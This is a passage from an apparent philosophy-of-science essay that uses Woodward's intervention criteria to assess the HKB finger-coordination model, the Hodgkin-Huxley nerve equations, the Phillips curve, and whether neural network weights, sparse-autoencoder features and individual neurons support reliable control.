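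The equation also held when different limbs were used. An arm and a leg have different natural frequencies, so Fuchs and Kelso add a constant to the right-hand side to represent the difference. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a constant of 0.1, the equation predicts that the mirror-image pattern will settle about 2° from perfect coordination and the parallel pattern about 6° from it. They report that experiments agree with such predictions.

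One weakness is that nobody can set a or b directly. Experimenters set the pace, and the equation doesn't give the number of beats per second at which b/a reaches 0.25, so they have to find the switching speed by observation. Nor can they change b by itself. Fuchs and Kelso derive the equation from a more detailed model of each finger as an oscillator, which gives

$$a = -\alpha - 2\beta r^2, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta r^2$$

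where r measures the size of the movement and α (negative) and β (positive) describe how strongly the fingers influence each other. Faster movements are smaller, so a faster pace lowers b and raises a at the same time. This is harmless for someone who only wants to change the pattern, because the ratio alone decides which patterns are stable.

The pacing signal may not be a clean intervention either. Jirsa and colleagues note that most studies assume, as a first approximation, that a metronome affects coordination only by setting the pace. If people also adjust the timing of each finger to the beat, the metronome affects coordination by a second route, which Woodward's definition of an intervention rules out.

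Meyer accepts that the model doesn't cover the human switch from walking to running. In *Two dimensionless parameters and a mechanical analogue for the HKB model*, Cass and Hogan (2021) found that, at biologically realistic settings, the full oscillator model predicts much behaviour that no experiment has yet shown. Either researchers haven't tested the right conditions or the model is wrong about that behaviour.

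### Does the finger equation explain anything?

Zednik and Joel Walmsley, a philosopher quoted by Meyer, both read the model as a covering-law explanation. Zednik argues that some other dynamical models describe mechanisms, including one by Esther Thelen and colleagues. Their model concerns babies who have repeatedly found a toy at place A and keep reaching there after they see someone hide it at place B. Zednik thinks the parts of this mechanism are spread across the baby's brain, body and surroundings.

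Zednik also sees a gap in the finger model, which can be criticised as merely descriptive. The model applies only to things that behave like coupled oscillators. Its equation doesn't show which things those are, but a description of the nerves and muscles would.

Meyer defends the finger model using Woodward's criteria. When Scholz and Kelso changed the pace of the finger movements, the phase difference changed as the equation predicted, so the relation is causal. The relation also held over the range of speeds that people can manage, so it is invariant enough to explain their movements. Mechanists who use Woodward's account to identify the causes in a mechanism therefore have no grounds for refusing to apply it here.

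Woodward, however, has called the model a "non-starter" as an explanation. He objects, in passages that Meyer quotes, that a theory must specify which structures or relations in the world its dependencies correspond to, and that this one doesn't. Meyer answers that the model is plainly about people moving their fingers, because otherwise nobody could have tested it, and that Woodward gives no clear standard for how much a model has to specify.

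Meyer's answer works for φ and the pace, both of which anyone can measure, but less well for a and b. Meyer treats a change of pace as a change in b/a, but the equation alone doesn't connect the two. The oscillator model does, but it doesn't specify what α and β stand for in the nervous system. The finger equation therefore supports changes of pace, nudges and changes of limb, but a doctor trying to restore coordination after a stroke couldn't use it to choose which nerves to stimulate.

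van Eck (2018), in *Rethinking the explanatory power of dynamical models in cognitive science*, reaches a similar view of the model of babies' reaching, but disagrees with Zednik that it describes a mechanism. The model relates the error to the memory of earlier reaches and to conditions such as how different the two hiding places look. These conditions are easy to change. Babies make the error less often when the hiding places look distinct, or when an adult holds them upright instead of letting them sit. For van Eck, facts about underlying mechanisms are evidence that the model has the right causes, but the explanation itself doesn't need them.

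### The squid's nerve

A nerve cell carries signals as brief pulses in the voltage across its membrane, called action potentials. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the pulse in the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre thick enough to hold an electrode. The main one, in the form given by *CellExcite*, a description of software for simulating such cells, is

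$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -\bar g_{Na}m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) - \bar g_{K}n^4\,(V-E_{K}) - \bar g_{L}(V-E_{L}) + I$$

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is any current an experimenter adds. The other three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak current. Each is a conductance (how easily the ions get through) multiplied by the difference between V and a *reversal potential* E, the voltage at which that current changes direction. The quantities m, h and n act like gates, ranging from 0 to 1 and changing over time in a way that depends on V.

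In a firing nerve, the voltage moves the gates, the gates alter the currents and the currents alter the voltage, so recordings of natural pulses can't easily separate one influence from another. Hodgkin and Huxley avoided this problem with the voltage clamp. As *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* describes it, the technique changes the membrane's voltage suddenly and then holds it constant. A feedback circuit holds it there by supplying whatever current is needed to cancel the current through the membrane.

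The voltage clamp is an intervention in the exact sense used in structural causal models, because it replaces the equation for V with a constant and leaves the equations for the gates unchanged. It also makes the total ionic current easy to measure. While V is constant, dV/dt is zero, so the current that the circuit supplies is equal and opposite to the sum of the ionic currents.

Next they had to separate sodium from potassium. The sodium reversal potential depends on the concentrations of sodium outside and inside the cell. At about 20°C,

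$$E_{Na} \approx 58\ \text{mV} \times \log_{10}\frac{[\text{Na}]_{\text{outside}}}{[\text{Na}]_{\text{inside}}}$$

Typical sodium concentrations for a squid axon are 440 millimoles per litre outside and 50 inside, so the reversal potential is about +55 mV. If an experimenter cuts the outside concentration tenfold, to 44, the logarithm falls by exactly 1 and the reversal potential falls by 58 mV, to about −3 mV. If the clamp holds V at 0, V − E is −55 mV before the change and sodium flows into the cell. Afterwards, V − E is +3 mV and sodium flows weakly out.

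Hodgkin and Huxley replaced sodium in the seawater around the axon with choline, an ion that hardly crosses the membrane. The reversal potential shifted by close to the calculated amount. The potassium current stayed much the same, so they could isolate the sodium current by subtracting one recording from the other. Hodgkin and Bernard Katz had already found in 1949 that an unclamped axon produces smaller pulses in water with less sodium, so the effect is not limited to clamped axons.

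Physiologists can measure and change most of the equation's parameters separately, so these parameters work as levers in this way. The sodium concentration in the bath sets E_Na, and the potassium concentration sets E_K. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in puffer fish, blocks the sodium conductance and spares the potassium conductance, while tetraethylammonium does roughly the opposite. In a nerve that is free to fire, tetrodotoxin also changes the potassium current, but only because the voltage no longer rises. The potassium term still gives the correct current for whatever voltage occurs. In the finger experiment, by contrast, a faster pace changes both a and b.

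### The dispute over Hodgkin and Huxley

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted formulas to their clamp recordings to get the curves for the gates, so their model combines physical laws with fitted formulas. They didn't know what the gates were. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* reports that their papers never mention ion channels, the proteins that let ions through the membrane.

Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that their model of the nerve pulse wasn't an explanation, and Craver sides with them in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*. He does so even though the model appears to be a "dream case" of covering-law explanation, since anyone can derive the features of the pulse from laws of physics and chemistry together with the conditions in the cell. Elsewhere he has argued that the model is deficient because it reveals too little about the molecules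 involved.

Several philosophers disagree. Weber (2008), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, argues that the fitting and some mistaken guesses about the mechanism do not count against the model, because its generalisations are invariant and it is modular, meaning that one relation can change while the rest stay in place. Invariance and modularity amount to two of the four conditions for control. Levy (2014), in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, sees the missing molecular detail as deliberate, since the model explains the behaviour of a whole cell as the sum of many small events. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, thinks that Craver and others have misread the original work, and that the model is causal and, in an important sense, explanatory.

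Woodward, who doesn't require an explanation to name the parts of a mechanism, also counts the nerve model as explanatory. He treats this case differently from the finger equation because, as Meyer reports, he thinks the nerve model is tied to a definite physical system.

The history supports Woodward on the question of control. Physiologists knew how to shrink a pulse, reverse a current or stop a nerve from firing years before anyone had identified a channel. But later knowledge of the channels made new interventions possible. Suzetrigine, a painkiller that US regulators approved in 2025, blocks one type of sodium channel found mainly in pain-sensing nerves. An equation with a single sodium term doesn't distinguish that type from the others, so nobody could have used it to choose this target.

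### Haavelmo, Lucas and the Phillips curve

Economists can rarely hold a variable fixed as physiologists do. They mostly have records of an economy that nobody has deliberately disturbed, but governments want to know what will happen if they intervene. Haavelmo addressed this problem in 1944 with the idea of *autonomy*. A relation is autonomous to the degree that it keeps holding when other relations in the economy change.

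Suppose, for example, that the quantity Q of wheat sold in a year depends on its price P and on rainfall R (all the numbers here are invented):

- Buyers: Q = 120 − 2P
- Farmers: Q = P + R

Setting the two quantities equal gives P = 40 − R/3. This formula fits perfectly year after year, and with a rainfall of 30 it correctly gives a price of 30. Suppose the government then taxes farmers 6 on each unit they sell. Farmers respond to the price they keep, so their equation becomes Q = P − 6 + R, and the price rises to 32, but the formula still gives 30. The buyers' equation remains correct because the tax didn't affect how buyers respond to the price, so it is autonomous with respect to this change. The price formula fails despite its perfect fit because it combines the behaviour of buyers and farmers.

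In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) develops his account of invariance using examples from econometrics as well as physics. He notes that his remarks on autonomy closely resemble the philosopher Daniel Hausman's idea of "independent alterability". Both ideas are close to separability in the fourth condition.

The Phillips curve is the best-known failure of autonomy. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared unemployment in Britain with wage growth from 1861 to 1957. Wages had risen faster when unemployment was low, and a curve fitted to the years before 1914 also came close to much of the later data. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a version for American prices and presented it as a menu of policy choices, in which a government could apparently reduce unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. They warned, however, that the curve might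 shift.

This seemed to work for a while. Between 1961 and 1969, American unemployment fell from 6.7 to 3.5 per cent while inflation rose from 1.0 to 5.5 per cent. But in 1975 unemployment was 8.5 per cent and inflation was 9.1 per cent, a combination far from the old curve.

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted the breakdown in the late 1960s. They argued that workers and firms take expected inflation into account when they agree on wages. A simple version of their equation, again with invented numbers, is

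$$\text{inflation} = \text{expected inflation} - (\text{unemployment} - 6)$$

with everything in per cent. As long as people expect inflation of 2 per cent, the data lie on the line "inflation = 8 − unemployment". A government that reads this line as a menu may push unemployment down to 4 per cent and expect inflation of 4 per cent, which is what it gets in the first year. If people then expect last year's inflation to continue, the second year brings 6 per cent and the third 8, with unemployment still at 4. The old line gives 4 per cent every time.

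Robert Lucas generalized the argument in 1976, in what economists now call the Lucas critique. The constants in a fitted economic model partly reflect how people have adapted to past policy. When the policy changes, people adapt again, and the constants change too. A model can therefore forecast well under an old policy and still be useless for comparing that policy with a new one.

The policy also changed expected inflation, another cause of inflation, so in Woodward's terms it wasn't an intervention on unemployment alone. The problem hadn't shown up in nearly a century of data because expectations had varied too little, or in the wrong way, for their effect to be visible.

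However, oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which would have raised both inflation and unemployment under any policy, so the 1970s were not a controlled experiment. The strongest evidence for Friedman and Phelps is that they predicted the failure, which they did by considering how workers and firms behave. This supports the mechanists' more modest claim that knowing the mechanism behind an equation helps people judge when it will fail. But the remedy was another equation, which turned expected inflation from a background condition into a variable. Hitchcock and Woodward consider this kind of improvement the most fundamental.

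### The four conditions applied

| Condition | Finger equation | Nerve equations | Original Phillips curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulable variables | Pace and choice of limbs, yes; a and b only indirectly | Yes, for voltage, ion concentrations and conductances | Partly, since governments can influence unemployment but not set it |
| Correct causal direction | Yes, from pace to pattern | Yes, and the clamp tests the effect of voltage on current separately | Disputed, because unexpected inflation may itself lower unemployment |
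| Invariance over the planned change | Good across ordinary speeds; other pairs of limbs need an extra term | Good across wide changes in voltage and sodium; other kinds of nerve cell need extra terms | Poor once governments tried to exploit it |
| Separability | Poor for a and b; good for pace if the metronome has no other effect | Good | Poor, because policy also changed expectations |

Of these equations, the Phillips curve had fitted the data for the longest time. Developers who use a scaling law to plan a training run also have to ask whether the planned change resembles the variation in the data used to fit the law.

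The nerve equations do best when tested by intervention, partly because of the voltage clamp and partly because maximum sodium conductance is the same physical property in every axon, even though its value varies. Physiologists who learned how to change it in one squid could therefore do the same in the next.

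## Evidence on whether weights are stable, interpretable parameters

Researchers who study neural networks start with the exact equations and can set any weight, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley had to work out the nerve equations from recordings. But knowing the equations and being able to set every variable is not enough for control. If it were, neural networks would be easier to control than any nerve or economy.

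A developer who wants a chatbot to stop giving one kind of answer can't look up which weights to change. Philosophers disagree about whether this is because the equations don't explain the network or because the explanation is too long for anyone to understand. Mathematical results and measurements suggest another reason, that a single weight has no fixed role.

### Does the full formula explain the output?

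In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that a network's formula already explains what the network does. Their example is a medical program that uses an 18-layer network to sort mammograms into four classes of breast density. To explain why the program called one image dense, they would list the image's pixel values, every weight, the connections between the layers, and the rule that the program picks the most probable class. The classification can be deduced from these, just as the drop of the mercury in Hempel and Oppenheim's thermometer can be deduced from the laws of expansion.

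Erasmus and colleagues count the weights among the law-like premises. It may be more natural to treat them as particular conditions, like the fact that a thermometer is made of glass, and the rules of the forward pass as the law. The deduction works either way, so the network's output has a covering-law explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues also argue that making an explanation more complicated never stops it from being an explanation. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from fifty narrower laws that together imply that law. The added complexity only makes the explanation harder to understand. They therefore reject the common view that networks become less explainable as they become more accurate, and they reserve the word "interpretation" for turning an explanation into one that people can understand more easily.

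Millière and Buckner take the opposite view. They accept that someone could write out a language model as one composite function, but think this would be "useless to provide a genuine explanation" of how the model behaves in specific contexts. They use "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of treating a phrase such as "it predicts the next word" or "it multiplies matrices" as if it settled what goes on inside the model.

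The charge of mere redescription is fair against those phrases, which are equally true of language models that behave very differently. It is less fair against the full formula with all its weights filled in. For the network with weights of 2 and 3, a mere redescription would list past results, such as an output of 6 for an input of 1 and an output of 12 for an input of 2. The network's exact equations also give the effect of changing h or a weight, and they meet the mapping requirement that the mechanists Kaplan and Craver set for explanatory models.

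### Whether a mathematical object has causes

Erasmus and colleagues also offer causal explanations of networks, in which the operations of each layer are causal processes. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, objects that a network is a mathematical function, which stays the same whichever computer runs it and doesn't cause anything. The only causes are the electrical events inside a particular computer, and people who ask for an explanation of a program usually aren't asking about those events.

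Buijsman finds that almost all of Woodward's definition of an intervention applies to neural networks, even if their outputs do not depend causally on their inputs and weights. Someone who sets an input or a weight overrides whatever would otherwise have determined its value, and can choose the change independently of everything else in the network. Any effect on the output has to pass through the function. Woodward states the definition in terms of causes, so Buijsman replaces "cause" with counterfactual dependence, which means that if the input had been different, the output would have been different.

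The flagpole problem remains, because equations can be read from output to input as well as from input to output. For example, algorithms can calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output. Buijsman restores the direction by appealing to the order of execution. A program computes its output after it reads its input, so overwriting the output at the last moment doesn't change the input. Whether this dependence counts as causation matters little to someone who wants to control a network. The result on a real computer matches the mathematics as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works.

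Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that surgical intervention on a deep network is impossible because the value of one node can't be disentangled from the values of all the others. This is wrong. Changing the first weight of the two-weight network from 2 to 4 leaves the second weight at 3. For an input of 1, h rises from 2 to 4 and the output from 6 to 12. Woodward's definition allows the change in h because h lies on the path from the weight to the output. The same operation works on a network with a billion weights. Grimsley is right that nobody can take in the whole pattern of dependence among so many nodes, but this only makes it hard to choose an intervention and doesn't prevent anyone from carrying one out.

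### Finding which weight to change

With the exact equations, we can easily find out what would happen if a particular weight were different by changing it and running the network. The developer needs to know the reverse, which is what to change to get a particular behaviour. The equations contain that answer, but finding it takes a search, like looking for the owner of a given number in a telephone directory sorted by name.

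Finding useful changes to a network's weights by trial and error takes too long. Pythia-70m, a small language model, has about 71 million weights. If one test run takes a hundredth of a second, trying a single change to each weight takes about eight days. Trying every pair of weights takes about 800,000 years, and useful changes may involve thousands of weights at once.

A shortcut is to use the gradient, which training computes anyway and which gives the slope of the loss for every weight in a single calculation. But a slope is only reliable for small changes. In the two-weight network, when the input is 1 and the correct output is 4, the loss is 2 and its slope with respect to the first weight is 6. Based on that slope, reducing the weight from 2 to 0 should lower the loss by 12, to −10, which is impossible for a squared error. The output actually falls to 0 and the loss rises to 8.

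Gradients can be poor predictors of how an intervention changes a network's loss. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), independent researcher Jordan McCann replaced the activations of one component at a time with their average and compared the change in loss with the change the gradient predicted. Across five trained copies of a small network, the correlation between predicted and measured changes ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and was negative in three. In Pythia-70m it was 0.05, but that figure is based on only six components.

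The correlation for Pythia-70m rose to 0.98 when McCann moved each component from its average to its actual value in 32 small steps and calculated a new gradient at each one. This works because the small steps add up to the true change, but it amounts to running the network many times. These tests changed activations, not weights, but a gradient describes only the effect of small changes in either.

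Millière and Buckner are right that the full formula is a poor guide to action. People can use it to calculate the effect of any change they specify, so it does more than redescribe the network. But to choose changes without trying them all, they need shorter rules, such as "this weight controls that behaviour".

### Different weights, same function

There is a mathematical obstacle to rules of that kind. The two-weight network uses the function max(0, ·), called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Both networks in the table below compute 6x for every positive x and 0 for every negative x.

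| Change to the first weight | Output of 3 × ReLU(2x), for positive x | Output of 1 × ReLU(6x), for positive x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6x | 6x |
| Set to 4 | 12x | 4x |
| Doubled | 12x | 12x |

These two networks give the same output for every input, but setting the first weight to 4 doubles the output of one and cuts the output of the other by a third. A rule about the value of that weight is therefore useless without the value of the other weight. Doubling the first weight has the same effect in both networks, because the output depends only on the product of the two weights, which also doubles.

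In any ReLU network, we can multiply all the weights leading into a neuron by a positive number c and divide all the weights leading out of it by c without changing the function the network computes. This is called *rescaling symmetry*. Since we can choose a different c for every neuron, infinitely many settings of the weights compute the same function.

A second symmetry, *permutation symmetry*, comes from the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and for a layer of 4,096 the number of orderings has more than 13,000 digits. So an intervention like "double the weights of neuron 17" may have the intended effect in one network but not in an equivalent one, unless we identify the neuron by what it does.

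Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have a further symmetry under which even the doubling rule fails. Their layers pass information along in a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. For example, if the list is (1, 0) and a later layer multiplies its numbers by weights of 2 and 0 and adds the results, it gets 2. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees changes the numbers to about (0.71, 0.71) and the weights to about (1.41, 1.41), but the result is still 2. Doubling the first weight, however, gives 4 before the rotation and 3 after it, because the rotation spreads the information from one number across two. According to McCann, the equations of a simple transformer permit any such rotation of the whole stream, as long as every part that reads from it or writes to it rotates too.

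Statisticians call a parameter *identifiable* if the data fix a single value for it. No amount of input and output data can identify the individual weights in the table, because the data fix only their product, at 6. Developers can read the weights of their own network, but what they learn about a weight in one network doesn't carry over to the next, whereas physiologists who had learned to block the sodium conductance in one squid axon could block it in any other.

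### Sloppy directions

Symmetries change the weights without changing the output, and many other changes to the weights barely affect it. Physicists call a combination of parameters *sloppy* if it can vary widely with little effect. Suppose a network computes y = 3a + 3b from two activations, and b stays within 1 per cent of a on all the training data. When a is 1, raising the first weight to 4 and lowering the second to 2 changes the output by a − b, which is at most 0.01. Raising only the first weight to 4 changes the output by 1, at least a hundred times as much.

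Training therefore strongly constrains the sum of these two weights but barely constrains their difference. Two training runs can end with very different values for each weight and still give the same predictions on almost every input. However, a sloppy direction may matter under new conditions, so an intervention that looks harmless on ordinary data can have effects elsewhere. For example, on an unusual input where a is 1 and b is 0, the original weights give 3 and the altered ones give 4.

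McCann's small network has eight attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. McCann found that two of the heads were practically unused, since removing either one changed the loss by less than 0.0001. Yet their output weights were about as large as those of heads that did useful work, so the size of a weight doesn't show how important it is. In copies trained separately, the weights of such heads ended up at unrelated values, because nothing in training made them similar.

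### Retraining from a different seed

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, including the starting weights. Researchers can test whether weights are stable by training the same architecture on the same task with a different seed and comparing the weights. They have to undo the symmetries before the comparison, because otherwise two networks that do the same thing in the same way could look unrelated.

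McCann studied a transformer with about 104,000 weights that processes strings of brackets. At each position, the network outputs which bracket is there, how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the string is still valid. McCann trained one copy fully, then trained four more from other seeds with the input and output weights fixed at the first copy's values, so that only the interior weights could vary. McCann then searched for the reordering, rescaling and rotation that would bring each new copy closest to the first.

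The copies behaved similarly, but their weights differed even after alignment. Three of the four matched the first copy's outputs to within a limit McCann set beforehand, and the fourth missed it by a factor of about two. After alignment, the worst-matching set of weights had a mean squared difference of 0.26 to 0.30, while the limit was 0.001. In other copies trained with no shared weights, the difference was 6.8 to 8.6.

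For control, it matters more whether the same components are important in each copy. McCann used the effect of removing each of ten components from the first copy to predict the effect of removing the matching component from the others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, so knowing which components matter most in the first network would provide a rough but unreliable guide to the others.

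Some of this disagreement may come from an imperfect search. A final round of refinement roughly halved the remaining difference between the weights, and a better method might reduce it further. The evidence also comes from only one very small network with a simple task.

McCann's second experiment compared the activations of nine copies of Pythia-70m, trained from different random seeds on ordinary text. It used *sparse autoencoders*, which are small networks trained to split another network's activations into candidate features. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Researchers hope that each number stands for something recognisable, such as a mention of a city.

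McCann trained an autoencoder on one copy and applied it to the others. In the middle and later layers, its reconstructions were less accurate than predicting the average activation every time. After McCann rotated the second copy's activations to fit the first copy's as closely as possible, the same autoencoder recovered between 85 and 99 per cent of the variance. The copies held much the same information, but in coordinates that differed by what looked like a random rotation.

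The coordinates also change within a single training run. McCann compared an early and a late checkpoint from one training run of Pythia-70m. An autoencoder trained on one checkpoint failed on the other, but after a rotation it recovered 73 per cent of the variance. So a researcher who has interpreted the weights at one stage of training may need to interpret them again later.

One of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with the others. Autoencoders trained separately on each copy had closely matching feature directions, with an average cosine of more than 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). McCann concludes that this common measure of agreement is misleading, which seems right, but the high value still needs explaining. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match for a direction among 4,096 candidates would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The autoencoders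 may have started from the same random values and kept much of them, in which case the match would not be evidence about the models.

### Convergence of representations

Other evidence suggests that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Simon and colleagues also list shared representations among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should cover.

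This is compatible with unstable weights, because researchers usually measure such similarity by comparing relations between inputs. Suppose one network represents a cat, a dog and a car by the pairs (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1). Another uses the same pairs rotated by 90 degrees, which gives (0, 1), (−0.1, 0.9) and (−1, 0). Every pair has changed, but the distances between them are identical, so the cat is still much closer to the dog than to the car. A measure based on distances or neighbours therefore shows perfect agreement, while a comparison of individual neurons shows hardly any.

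The amount of convergence also depends on how similarity is measured. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores partly by chance. They corrected for this using the scores they got after shuffling which inputs were paired. After the correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of inputs showed little of the apparent convergence. Different networks still placed the same inputs close together, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

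An equation about neighbour relations might therefore hold across many networks even if an equation about single weights would not. But developers can't set neighbour relations directly. To move "cat" closer to "car", they have to change the weights or the training data, and the right weight change differs between networks.

### Finding the same features twice

Sparse autoencoders were meant to get around the problem of unreadable weights by recovering the features a model actually uses. If they did, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in random seed. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds.

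The result held in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders that penalise the total size of the feature values were more consistent than those that keep only a fixed number of the largest values, even when both used equally few features at a time.

The language model was the same each time, so the disagreement comes from the method of dividing it up. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. The features can still be useful for control, since two different sets of features can both let someone change the model's behaviour as intended. But finding a feature once is weak evidence that it is one of the network's own parts.

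Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and other standard methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. To guard against such false discoveries, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty and to test it against alternatives. They also think the field needs to ask whether its questions have a single answer.

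### Features that share neurons

Autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons.

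Three features can share two neurons if each feature has its own direction and the directions are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's coordinates, adds the results and applies a ReLU. When only A is present, the sum is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and the ReLU turns the negative sums into 0. The scheme works well as long as features rarely occur together. When A and B are both present, the reading for each is only 0.5.

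Suppose someone switches off the first neuron to remove feature A. A disappears, but the readings for B and C also fall from 1 to 0.75. The edit therefore fails separability, the fourth condition for control. The exact equations correctly predict this side effect, but the edit still causes it.

Early measurements suggested that most neurons were uninterpretable. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7 per cent) captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activation. However, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples of both superposition and single-meaning neurons in language models.

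Such counts depend on which features someone treats as basic. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes two small hand-built networks that sort points on a square into four classes. If the basic features are horizontal and vertical position, the first network's neurons have single meanings and the second's have mixed meanings. If the basic features are the two diagonals, this is reversed, even though the weights are the same.

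### The case for readable neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

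Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to start this line of research, also revisited the image model InceptionV1. When Cammarata and others first studied it, they could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them made sense. Cammarata concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for this model, and that many apparently mixed neurons started with one idea and extended to related ones. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

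The essay is explicitly informal and presents a working hypothesis. The 90 per cent figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one concept. If a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to campaign hats, researchers have to decide whether it represents one concept or two.

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word or part of a word (a *token*) to a few of its many sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the chosen sub-networks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95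 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic fellowship programme) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the sampled cases.

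Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of weights and adds the result to the residual stream. If the neuron promotes "John", the list as a whole represents "John", and no single number in it does. Rescaling makes the list larger and the activation smaller, or the reverse, so the neuron still adds the same thing. Reordering the neurons changes only its position. Rotating the residual stream changes every number in the list, but the parts that read the stream rotate too, so the neuron still promotes "John". A description of the neuron's effect on the output therefore stays true under all the symmetries that make a single weight uninterpretable.

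Shone and Dunlap also report that these lists steer a model's behaviour about as well as directions learned by training. Removing a fact is harder. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons were related to it.

Even if a short description fits nearly every neuron a model needs, a developer still has to work out what those neurons do together, and there can be hundreds of thousands of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's test to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many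 neurons.

inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one job. On current evidence, the old view that most neurons are unreadable looks too pessimistic for recent models, and the exact proportion depends on choices that reasonable people would make differently.

### Which conditions weights meet

The exact equations of a particular network meet all four conditions for control more fully than the nerve equations do. Anyone with access to the network can set any weight. The order of execution fixes the direction of influence from weights to output. The equations hold for changes of any size, and overwriting one weight leaves the others unchanged.

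A rule that links one weight to one behaviour supports intervention much less well. The weight is still manipulable and the direction is still right, but the rule is not invariant. Setting the weight to 4 has a different effect in an equivalent network, and perhaps in the same network after more training. Separability usually fails as well. We can change the weight alone, but we can't change just one of the behaviours that depend on it, because those behaviours share neurons.

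A neuron's whole list of outgoing weights is a better candidate for intervention than a single weight. People can often describe its effect, which doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, order or rotation. But the evidence comes from individual trained models, so it doesn't establish that a copy trained from another seed would have a neuron for "John". A rule meant to survive retraining has to use quantities that the copies share. For example, the networks 3 × ReLU(2x) and 1 × ReLU(6x) have different weights, but the product of the weights is 6 in both.

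## Derivations from simplified networks that can be solved exactly

If a network is simple enough, researchers can use its training rule to derive an equation for a quantity that all copies of the network share, such as the product of two weights. Solving the equation gives a formula for the whole course of training. Simon and colleagues compare these models to the hydrogen atom, a simple case that gives physicists intuition about more complicated ones.

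If the mathematics is correct, the formula holds for any network that satisfies the model's assumptions. Realistic networks violate some of those assumptions, so for them the formula is a conjecture that needs testing.

### A two-layer linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks without a nonlinear step such as the ReLU. These networks can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, however many layers they have. Their learning is still nonlinear, because each layer's updates depend on the weights in the other layers.

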